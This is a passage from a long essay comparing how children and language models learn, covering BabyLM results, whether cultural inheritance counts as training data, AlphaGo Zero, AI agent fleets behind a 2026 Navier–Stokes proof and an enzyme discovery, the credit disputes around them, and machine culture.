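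The effects of these scientists' deaths can't show how likely others were to make their greatest discoveries without them. The researchers could identify the scientists as eminent only because they had already done their major work, and they had usually trained others to continue it. A fair test would have to remove them from science at 25, when no one yet knew which of their contemporaries to compare them with.

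## Whether a child's cultural inheritance counts as training data

Every scientist in these studies had learned a language, a number system and most of a field from other people before discovering anything. Children also inherit a language and a number system, which complicates a common comparison between people and language models. By early adolescence a child has heard roughly 100 million words, while developers train large models on trillions. The child therefore seems to be far more sample-efficient, meaning that it performs better for a given amount of data or experience. One reply is that the comparison leaves out the thousands of years of other people's experience that the child also benefits from.

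### How large the gap is

Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on their surroundings. Someone who also reads two or three books a week could reach 400 million words by age 20. DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This is about 25 trillion words at 0.77 words per token, the rate used in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026).

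| Learner | Words heard or read | Model's words for each of the learner's |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | 4.2 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 420,000 |
| Thirteen-year-old, usual estimate | 100 million | 250,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | 63,000 |

A person who hears a million words a month would need about two million years to hear as much. Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude in 2023, and it has grown since then. The research group Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold each year.

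Part of the gap between children and large models reflects what they learn. A large model learns dozens of languages, computer code and a good deal of law and chemistry, which a five-year-old doesn't. Frank also points out that researchers tend to give models complex reasoning tasks and children simple ones with plenty of help. But a child who has heard only a few million words can learn the rules of a new board game at school, so the difference in tests cannot explain the whole gap.

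### Models on a child's ration

The yearly BabyLM contest tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules, which also limit repetition. A model that reads a thousand-word article ten times has used a thousand words of text but had ten thousand words of exposure (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). A 100-million-word corpus can therefore provide up to a billion words of exposure. Children hear most sentences once, though they may go over some of them in memory.

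The standard grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that the best BabyLM model they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 percent. The researchers cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words of input.

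This gap is much smaller than the word counts suggest, and better design accounts for some of the improvement. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia-160M, an ordinary small model, scored only 65 percent after 1.6 billion words. But its weights had been updated only about a thousand times by then, so the low score may be due more to too few updates than to too little data.

The small models do worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on up to 100 million words score barely above chance on such questions. Linguists have long argued over whether children need inborn rules of grammar to learn this from so little evidence. Bazin and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish whether children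 need such rules.

A more serious shortfall, reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), is that models of this size showed no robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt. This is the closest thing a model has to learning a board game from a short explanation. The paper cites evidence that the circuits for it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Progress has also slowed. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, averaged 63.0 on the language tasks when the organisers retrained it on 100 million words for comparison in 2025, while the best new entry averaged 58.4.

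### An account with separate entries

Words are only one thing a learner starts with or receives. A fuller account keeps the others apart:

| Entry | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Words in one lifetime | About 100 million by age 13 | About 25 trillion |
| Other sensory experience | Up to 10¹⁵ bytes of vision by age four | None, or whatever images and sound its developers add |
| Genome or design | At most 750 megabytes | The architecture and training program |
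| Cultural inheritance | Language, numbers, techniques, lessons, tools | Much of the same, where people have recorded it |
| Tools at test time | Pencil, calculator, books | Calculator, web search, long prompts |

The figure for vision comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who estimated that a four-year-old has seen fifty times as many bytes as the largest text collections contain, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). At two bytes a token, DeepSeek's text comes to about 6.6 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has seen only about fifteen times as many. By either comparison, the child no longer seems to learn from little data.

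But most of those bytes repeat the ones before, since a kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next. The same paper cites an estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, while behaviour expresses only about ten. At ten bits a second, four years of waking life come to about 72 megabytes. Learning probably uses much more than that, so the entry could be anywhere between 72 megabytes and 10¹⁵ bytes. Blind children also learn to talk, so language at least can't depend on most of the visual data. Gul and colleagues report that no BabyLM submission trained on text and images beat the organisers' own models, but this is weak evidence about children, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for walking round a kitchen and picking things up.

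The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. This is an upper bound on the genetic information for the brain, because much of the sequence has no known function and much of the rest concerns other parts of the body. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers, which would take up 800 gigabytes even at four bits each, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

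Some writers compare evolution to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. On this view, a child is born already trained by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. Frank lists evolution first among the possible explanations of children's efficiency, since infants may be born with some grasp of objects and agents, or with brains wired to acquire it quickly. Yet the genome is far too small to hold a large trained network. It can hold instructions for building a good learner, and a short instruction, such as to attend to faces and voices, might greatly reduce the data a child needs later. The genome's nearest counterpart in a model is the architecture and training program, which engineers arrived at through many experiments. Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to these produced the best BabyLM entries, so a better design can partly replace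 data.

A comparison of training data should also list the tools available during a test, because they change a score without changing the learner. V4-Pro accepts a prompt of a million tokens, which is nearly as many words as a child in the most talkative surroundings hears in a month. A model given a textbook in its prompt before an exam has received more data than its training figures show, as has a pupil taking an open-book exam.

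### The case for adding earlier people's experience

The case for counting culture as training data begins with the searching it saves a child. Opening a four-digit combination lock by trial and error takes about 5,000 attempts on average. Someone who hears the code from a friend opens it on the first attempt, but is not 5,000 times better at opening locks. Many things children learn quickly are like the code, in that someone else has already found the answer. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of the wheel, which people seem to have invented only once, although anyone who has seen a cart can grasp the idea. If a child learns about wheels from one example, much of the credit belongs to whoever invented them.

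The next premise is that people have reshaped what they pass on so that it is easier to learn. In a 2008 experiment, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught people invented names for 27 pictures of coloured, moving shapes. Each learner studied only about half of the pictures but had to name them all, and those answers became the language taught to the next learner. Over ten "generations" the languages became easier to learn. In the first version of the experiment, this happened partly because one name came to cover many pictures. In a second version, the researchers removed duplicate names before passing the language on, and the words developed parts that stood for colour, shape and movement. Learners could then work out the names of many pictures they had not studied.

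These languages changed without anyone designing them, because learners forgot the irregular names and reproduced the regular ones. The participants already spoke a human language and may have borrowed its structure, but the experiment shows how repeated learning can change a language so that people learn more of it from a small sample. Real languages have passed through many more learners, most of them children. A child may therefore learn more from 100 million words of a real language than from 100 million words of a code that no one has learned before.

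This advantage depends on the learner. Bazin and colleagues describe GPT-2 models that scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or of Wikipedia. In another study, a model did better with a corpus that included speech to children. Even if such speech is easier for children to learn from, these models don't consistently learn better from it. Human learners shaped language to suit themselves, so its structure may help models less than it helps children.

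The third premise is that inherited tools improve performance on tests of individual ability. Some societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many", while others used parts of the body to count to 10, 12, 17 or 28. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Frank and colleagues asked Pirahã adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread. They did this well when they could see the spools but made more mistakes when the spools were hidden. In later work, English speakers who had to repeat speech aloud during similar tasks made similar mistakes. Number words seem to help people remember exact quantities as well as communicate them.

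School has a broader effect. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets in 2018 and estimated that an extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by about one to five points. Henrich and Muthukrishna note that some of the largest gains in test scores over the past century were on pattern puzzles that psychologists had considered free of culture. School may partly teach the kind of thinking that earns high scores on these tests. Their review also reports that schooling often weakens children's ability to find their way through forests and deserts.

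Inherited knowledge may also make further learning easier. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' repeated reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to age raised to the power κ (kappa). If κ is 1, a tenth more experience raises the odds by a tenth. The estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 a tenth more experience nearly triples the odds. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of child-directed speech, κ was around 1.

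A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and say it the next day. One explanation is that children use the words and grammar they already have to work out new ones. If so, culture is less like extra data than a better way of using data. But children's memory, attention and speech also mature in these years, and the study cannot separate these changes from the effects of language. Parents reported what children said, so some of the acceleration may come from better control of the mouth.

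### The case against counting it twice

A child receives only the results of earlier generations' trial and error, however long it took. A Tukanoan girl learns to let manioc starch stand for two days by working beside her mother, without experiencing the illnesses of people who tried shortcuts. She learns through speech, sight and practice, which the account already includes under words and sensory experience. Adding the earlier trials would count the same lesson twice.

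The same reasoning follows from the definition of intelligence that François Chollet, the designer of the ARC reasoning tests, proposed in 2019. He defines it as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. A newborn knows no number words, so they count as experience rather than prior knowledge, and the child's lifetime input already includes them.

Counting history as part of the child's training data would also fail to show that the model learns as efficiently as the child. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived and that each heard 100 million words, or 10¹⁹ words in all. If a child inherits the experience behind those words, the child's total is about 400,000 times the size of DeepSeek's training set. But the model learned from textbooks, proofs and manuals that the same people wrote, so its total would have to include nearly all of the same 10¹⁹ words.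 Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, attributes part of the success of language models to their ability to capture the patterns of culture in text. If history counts for both, the two totals differ by only a few parts in a million, so comparing them no longer distinguishes a good learner from a bad one.

The objection is correct about the quantity of data but doesn't address its quality. If two learners each read 100 million words, one from textbooks and the other from randomly selected chat, the first would get more of what other people had already discovered. Equal word counts would therefore not make the comparison fair. Both learners should get the same material, or material of similar quality, with each word still counted once.

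BabyLM's organisers have had to decide this in practice. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a larger language model. That model had learned from far more than 100 million words, and its writing passed on some of the benefit. Under the current rules, a teacher model may write text for a competing model, and only the words the competing model receives count towards its limit. If the competing model also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, the teacher's own training words count too.

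The first rule counts only what the student receives from the teacher, just as the double-counting objection counts only what a child receives from its ancestors. The second also counts the search behind it, which here means the teacher's whole training set. A list of probabilities carries much more information than the single word a teacher chooses, but the extra information is far smaller than that training set. The second rule makes sense as a way to close a loophole in a contest, but it greatly overstates what the student received.

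### The cost of knowledge and the cost of a lesson

Both sides are right, but about different kinds of effort. Let P be the effort of producing a body of knowledge and T the effort of passing it to one more learner. If n people learn it, the total effort is P + nT, and the average per learner is P/n + T. For the lock, P is about 5,000 attempts and T is the effort of communicating four digits. With one learner, almost all the effort is in the search. With a million learners, the search comes to 0.005 attempts each, and nearly all the effort is in telling people the combination. Reshaping knowledge to make it easier to learn adds a little to P and lowers T for every later learner.

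Which cost matters depends on the question:

| Question | What to count | Answer for child and model |
|---|---|---|
| Which gets more from the same material? | Each learner's own input | The child, in the language tests so far |
| What does one more learner cost? | T | Years of upbringing for a child, the copying of a file for a model |
| What would it take to start from nothing? | P and T | Much of human history for either |

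The answer to the first question comes from experiments such as BabyLM and Frank's vocabulary study, and better training methods could change it. The answer to the second favours models, because each child has to learn to read separately, whereas a company trains a model once and then copies it. DeepSeek's 25 trillion words of training text, divided among 250,000 copies, come to 100 million each, about as many as a thirteen-year-old has heard. But the copies all contain the same knowledge, which limits how much they gain by working as a team.

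The third question is whether an ability could arise without inheritance, and here leaving out P would be a mistake. A figure of 100 million words is right for a human mind learning mathematics that already exists, but not for one producing modern mathematics, because it leaves out nearly everyone who developed that mathematics.

### People without number words

Researchers could not ethically raise a child without culture. The few children who have grown up in extreme isolation have usually also suffered neglect or abuse, so their difficulties have more than one possible cause. Deaf people who grow up without a sign language offer better evidence, because many have families, friends and jobs. They often invent their own gestures, known as homesign.

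In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested a few adult homesigners in Nicaragua. The homesigners earned money and lived among people who counted, but they did not reliably hold up the right number of fingers for groups of more than three. They also could not always match one group of objects to another when the groups had more than three objects.

These adults were born as late in history as their neighbours, after the same effort had gone into developing number words. They benefited little from that effort because nobody had passed on a count list in a form they could use. This supports treating culture as training data only when it reaches the learner. It also supports Henrich and Muthukrishna, since people with ordinary brains and decades of experience had not worked out for themselves what most of their neighbours learned as small children.

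### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Google DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and played itself 4.9 million times in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered opening sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and then shifted toward some that people seldom played.

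AlphaGo Zero had to discover how to play Go well by itself, and it played so many games that a person playing ten a day would need more than 1,300 years to match it. It mastered ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the board, only late in its training. Human beginners learn about ladders sooner and from far less data because a teacher can show them one in a minute, which is the advantage one would expect from inheriting the idea.

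It would therefore be unfair to compare the program's 4.9 million games with the few thousand that a student plays. If the question is about starting from nothing, the program should be compared with everyone who developed the game, who together may well have played more games than it did. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can replace a long cultural search when it can play millions of games quickly and the rules determine who won. Few human problems meet these conditions. A cook who soaked manioc for less time, for example, might not see the result for years. The program also inherited the rules and a learning method that people had designed, so it too had a small cultural inheritance.

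### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Another way to test the account is to limit what a model inherits. In December 2025, a group that included the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced Ranke-4B, a family of models each trained only on text from before a cutoff date between 1913 and 1946. Each learned from 80 billion tokens, about 600 times as many words as a thirteen-year-old has heard. The 1913 version has the design of a modern model but inherits only text written before the First World War.

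Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would show that the model could add to what it had inherited, but not that it learned as efficiently as Einstein, who had read far less. Failure would be hard to interpret, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover it.

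In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford tried something easier with talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it examples of programs in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991, and asked it to write others. It managed some very simple ones, often by making a small change to an example, but did far worse than a similar model trained on the modern web. Talkie could make some use of the small amount of later culture in the prompt, but most of a modern model's programming ability evidently comes from the programmers' work in its training data.

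Such models need careful checking, because a wrongly dated scan or a modern editor's introduction can add later knowledge to the training data. The data also includes only what people wrote down and libraries later digitised. A bowyer in 1913 could learn how a bow's limb should bend by watching a master work, and much of that know-how was never written down.

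## Teams of AI agents compared with one person and with a society

Like scientists, the best AI models now rarely work from memory alone. Developers give a model a search engine and a place to run code, and may set thousands of copies to work on one problem. A claim that AI has overtaken humans, or fallen short of them, may therefore compare a team with an individual.

### Three comparisons

| People | AI | What the comparison measures |
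|---|---|---|
| One person without notes or a computer | One model without tools | What each has learned and can work out from it |
| One person with books, software and time | One model with search, code and databases | How well each does a job with suitable equipment |
| A research community | A fleet of agents that share results | How much each organisation discovers, how soon and at what cost |

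The first comparison only stops either side from getting more help during the test. Even this does not separate ability from culture, because the person without notes still has a language, arithmetic and years of schooling.

Equipment can decide the second comparison. In a post for Anthropic, Luebbert describes asking several AI agents to collect gene sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset. When the researchers gave the same models a tool written for the purpose, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. If an agent and a biologist were compared on this task and only one of them had the tool, that one would do much better.

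A person and a model can also work together, which makes it even harder to decide what to compare. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20 percent of the designs worked, though the success rate ranged from zero for some targets to 90 percent for others. Anthropic expects expert protein designers to get better results by guiding the model as it works. If so, an expert with Claude would do better than either alone, and comparing only Claude alone with an expert alone would leave out the best option.

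Both sides of the third comparison combine people and AI. Research communities use AI models every day, and human researchers choose a fleet's problem, instructions and hardware. Two discoveries from September 2026 show how much harder this makes it to compare the two sides.

### Ten thousand agents and a spinning fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it does not always do so. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can form a vortex that narrows and stretches until its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

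The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another. It asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and had received some of these ideas. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

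This arrangement resembles the partly connected groups in the remedy game, which explored separately before combining what they found. But OpenAI reports no run in which every agent shared everything from the start, so nobody knows how much it helped. The company also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in at most 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The effort was larger when measured by output, since the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 100 billion words. A person dictating 150 words a minute would need about 5,500 working years to produce that many.

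The agents did in less than four days what no mathematician had managed in a career, but they may not have used much less effort than everyone who has worked on the problem since Leray combined. Fifty people working on it full-time for 90 years would have done 4,500 years of work. The agents' great advantage over the research community was that they could do centuries of work within a single week.

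They also inherited a great deal. Mathematicians had stated the problem precisely, developed methods for studying it and published them where the agents could read them. Lean, the program that checked the proof, draws on libraries of definitions and theorems that people spent years writing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. But human experts had the same literature and had not found the proof, so inherited knowledge explains how anyone could get close to an answer but not why the agents reached it when they did.

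### Who deserves credit for the proof

OpenAI started the project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a group of famous problems that includes Navier–Stokes. It later realised that the rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem without viscosity in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

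Buckmaster and Alpöge had developed some of their work with Codex. They say this work may have influenced the AI's output without attribution, according to *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026). *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that his Codex sessions influenced the direction OpenAI took.

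OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says the proofs differ significantly, and it acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced problem without viscosity. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out.

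Even by OpenAI's account, the discovery was not fully independent. The rumour contained no mathematics, but it suggested that the problem was within reach, which is useful to anyone deciding which problem to give 10,000 agents. Under the definition of social learning used here, hearing that a problem is solvable counts as learning from someone else. A historian counting multiple discoveries would have to decide whether to treat it the same way.

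Buckmaster and Alpöge, the closest known rivals to OpenAI's fleet of agents, were experts who had used Codex. Two mathematicians working without AI would probably have been weaker rivals.

### A pattern beside a known enzyme

The other discovery came from about 950 Claude agents that searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says they worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now a gene-editing tool, as an odd series of repeats in the DNA of bacteria.

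The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). One system, in large viruses that infect bacteria, had a partner gene and a long row of repeats, each about 200 letters long. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session records show Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA itself. Laboratory tests found that the repeats appear as separate RNA molecules during infection. The system's function is unknown, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

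Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team found the same thing first. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had known about the repeats for more than a year without publishing. The team often used Claude to write code and draft papers, and shared unpublished results with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking the work, and thinks it more likely that human direction and earlier knowledge played a larger part than "autonomous discovery" implies.

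Anthropic responds that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system, that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists cannot see those transcripts. The Copenhagen work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare the two findings.

The researchers' contribution varied by stage. Anthropic says that its scientists supplied only the first prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny points out that, according to the technical report, agents first searched and wrote their reports without human intervention, and the human authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

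The agents also inherited the database, which other scientists had filled with sequences, and the knowledge that a row of repeats might matter. Before CRISPR was known, a biologist might have had little reason to examine one. The enzyme was already known. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports the complaint that spotting a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what it does. The complaint is reasonable for this find, but less so for the Navier–Stokes proof, which answered the question completely.

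Which group came first also depends on the milestone. If Mestre's account is right, Copenhagen probably noticed the repeats first, but Anthropic published first. Nobody has explained the system yet. Both groups included people using Claude, so the result is weak evidence about how people compare with machines.

The disputes could affect later discoveries. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work, and Mestre has stopped using Claude. A society's stock of ideas depends on people's willingness to share them. Scientists who keep their best work away from the tools lose the tools' help, and if they also keep it from one another, everyone has fewer ideas to combine.

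### Are models more like libraries or inventors?

Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that people should think of large models as cultural and social technologies rather than mainly as intelligent agents. Writing, print and libraries let people use what others have learned. Markets and bureaucracies condense information from millions of people into a price or a file. On this view, a large model does something similar with text and pictures, so asking whether it is as clever as a person is a little like asking that about a library.

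Gopnik's group had earlier tested a stronger claim, that models imitate better than they innovate. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik gave people and models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass, with a choice of a ruler, a stove or a teapot with a round base. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot is more useful because its base can be traced. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 percent of the time, adults about 95 percent, and GPT-4, the best of the models, about 76 percent. Some other models did far worse.

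These scores already showed a difference of degree, since 76 percent is well above the one in three expected from guessing. The general claim that models cannot innovate is untenable after the discoveries of 2026, because no text contained the Navier–Stokes proof for a model to imitate. The narrower claim that models have more difficulty learning by exploring a physical world is still plausible. A computer can check a proof, but human scientists had to do the laboratory work on the enzyme.

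The cultural-technology view holds up better than the claim about imitation, because it concerns where a model's knowledge comes from. It may even describe a fleet of agents better than a single model. Trading in a market can produce a price that no trader knew, yet few people call the market an agent. Ten thousand agents exchanging 2.7 million messages are likewise an organisation that combines scattered information. But this comparison implies that a cultural technology can do more than retrieve what people already know, unlike a library, which cannot prove theorems.

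Evans makes a similar adjustment in later work with Guilbeault and colleagues. They still prefer to describe AI as a cultural and social technology, but they add that it has dynamics of its own. In their account, the same model is both an instrument for reading a culture and a new actor that changes it. They acknowledge that these two descriptions are in tension.

### What people learn from machines

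Machines also influence human culture. In *Machine culture* (2023), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that machines affect all three parts of cultural evolution: models produce new variants, chatbots pass ideas on, and recommendation systems help select which ones spread. The co-authors include Henrich, Derex, Bonnefon and McElreath, whose work on human culture supplied much of the evidence above.

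The clearest record comes from Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades but improved after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had made before, and these were better on average than earlier novel moves. Because a program rated the moves, players who simply copied machines would score well, but the improvement also appeared when players departed from known sequences, which suggests that they learned something more general.

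Players have also learned how to beat machines. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found a way to trick KataGo into losing a large circle of stones, and won more than 97 percent of its games. The method was simple enough to teach to a person. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

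People don't always keep using what they learn from a machine. In an earlier experiment (Brinkmann et al., *Hybrid social learning in human–algorithm cultural transmission*, 2022), chains of participants solved puzzles, and in some chains an algorithm took one turn. The participants right after it did better, but the benefit soon faded because later participants returned to the strategies that came naturally to them.

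Mathematics could suffer a similar loss. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of checking, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding. According to Voss, the letter was a response to the race over Navier–Stokes. A computer can confirm every step of a proof that no person understands. Like the manioc recipe, such a proof would be causally opaque to its users, who could rely on the theorem but could not adapt the method to a new problem.

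### Numbers, copying and variety

The collective brain hypothesis ties invention to a group's size, accurate copying and variety. Groups of AI agents can be larger than most human groups and copy more accurately, because a company can duplicate a trained model in moments.

Henrich's formula for Tasmania, −α + β(0.577 + ln N), shows why adding more copies of an AI agent may not be enough to increase a team's skill. Exact copies have no copying loss, so α is zero. If they also behave identically, there is no variation, so β is zero too. The formula then gives zero change in average skill, however many copies there are.

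Suppose that copying is still perfect but the agents vary. The gain is about 5.2β with 100 agents and 9.8β with 10,000, so using a hundred times as many agents slightly less than doubles the gain, while doubling their variety doubles it. This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes learners copying the best performer, and real agents can also divide a problem between them. But it suggests why OpenAI told its groups to try different approaches.

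Teams of AI agents may lack variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to many language models. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest compared time to a weaver. Different companies had built the models, so combining models from several companies may add less variety than expected. However, the finding may not apply to tasks very different from writing metaphors, such as proving theorems, and developers can widen a search by giving agents different prompts, data or starting results.

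Low variety also makes agents worse at checking one another. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of n agents is only as accurate as averaging those of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones. An outside check such as the proof checker Lean avoids this problem because it rejects an invalid proof no matter how many agents accept it, but few fields have such a check.

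Copying a model passes on only what it learned in training. What an agent works out during a task stays in its own working notes unless it tells the others. OpenAI's agents shared such results in messages and summaries, which can leave out important details, as a human teacher's explanations can.

### Do groups of agents accumulate anything?

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tests what happens when agents die and only their writings remain. Language-model agents with limited lifespans move around a grid, gather and exchange energy, talk and reproduce. They can also write texts that stay on the grid, where later agents can read and change them. The models' internal settings do not change during a run, so lasting know-how has to build up in the texts.

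A separate AI system, the AI Anthropologist, studied the records without intervening. The agents developed cooperative norms, divided labour, attempted government, and wrote branching families of texts that built on earlier ones. Differences between runs could often be traced to particular innovations and ways of organising.

These would be signs of cumulative culture, but language models have already read about governments and the division of labour. An agent that sets up a council may be recalling human history, much as a chimpanzee may reinvent nut cracking without copying another chimpanzee. Researchers could test this as they do with apes, by giving a single new agent the same materials, letting it work for as long as the whole population did, and seeing whether it produced anything as good.

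A 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes used a simpler game. In each round, an agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount given, so everyone gained if everyone was generous. Each generation had 12 agents. The six that earned the most survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative, while groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. The results for Claude also varied from run to run. These models are now old, so their ranking matters little, but the experiment shows that a group's culture can depend on small differences at the start as well as on the model.

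Jonathan Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, avoided the problem of inherited human culture by training agents from scratch on tasks such as remembering sequences and finding short routes. New agents could watch the previous generation while they learned but had to perform without it. They outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime, whereas in the totem pole experiment with people, the lone workers beat the chains. The difference is likely due in part to long-trained programs getting stuck in early habits, which new ones do not have. The agents also had to balance watching with trying things for themselves, because those that relied too much on their predecessors stopped improving.

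These experiments show that artificial agents can improve on what earlier agents leave them, but not yet that a population of agents can build up know-how far beyond both its training data and what one agent could do with the same computing time.

### What it means for forecasts

People who forecast the effects of AI disagree about what the collective brain implies. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many modest improvements, which people trade and copy across an economy. A laboratory with one unusually clever system would still depend on everyone else's improvements, so it would be unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. This argument is stronger if humans succeeded collectively rather than through the power of individual brains.

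Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from human evolution. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build up a culture but have accumulated very little. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had enormous effects in a short time by evolutionary standards. On this reading, culture resulted from a better brain, and a mind better than ours might gain a comparable advantage over us.

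In 2017, AlphaGo Zero surpassed in three days what people had learned about Go over centuries. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple, general method can outdo a large stock of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that doing most jobs well requires a great many separate pieces of know-how. The proofs of 2026 weaken this reply because research mathematics is far less narrow than Go, though both have a clear test of success.

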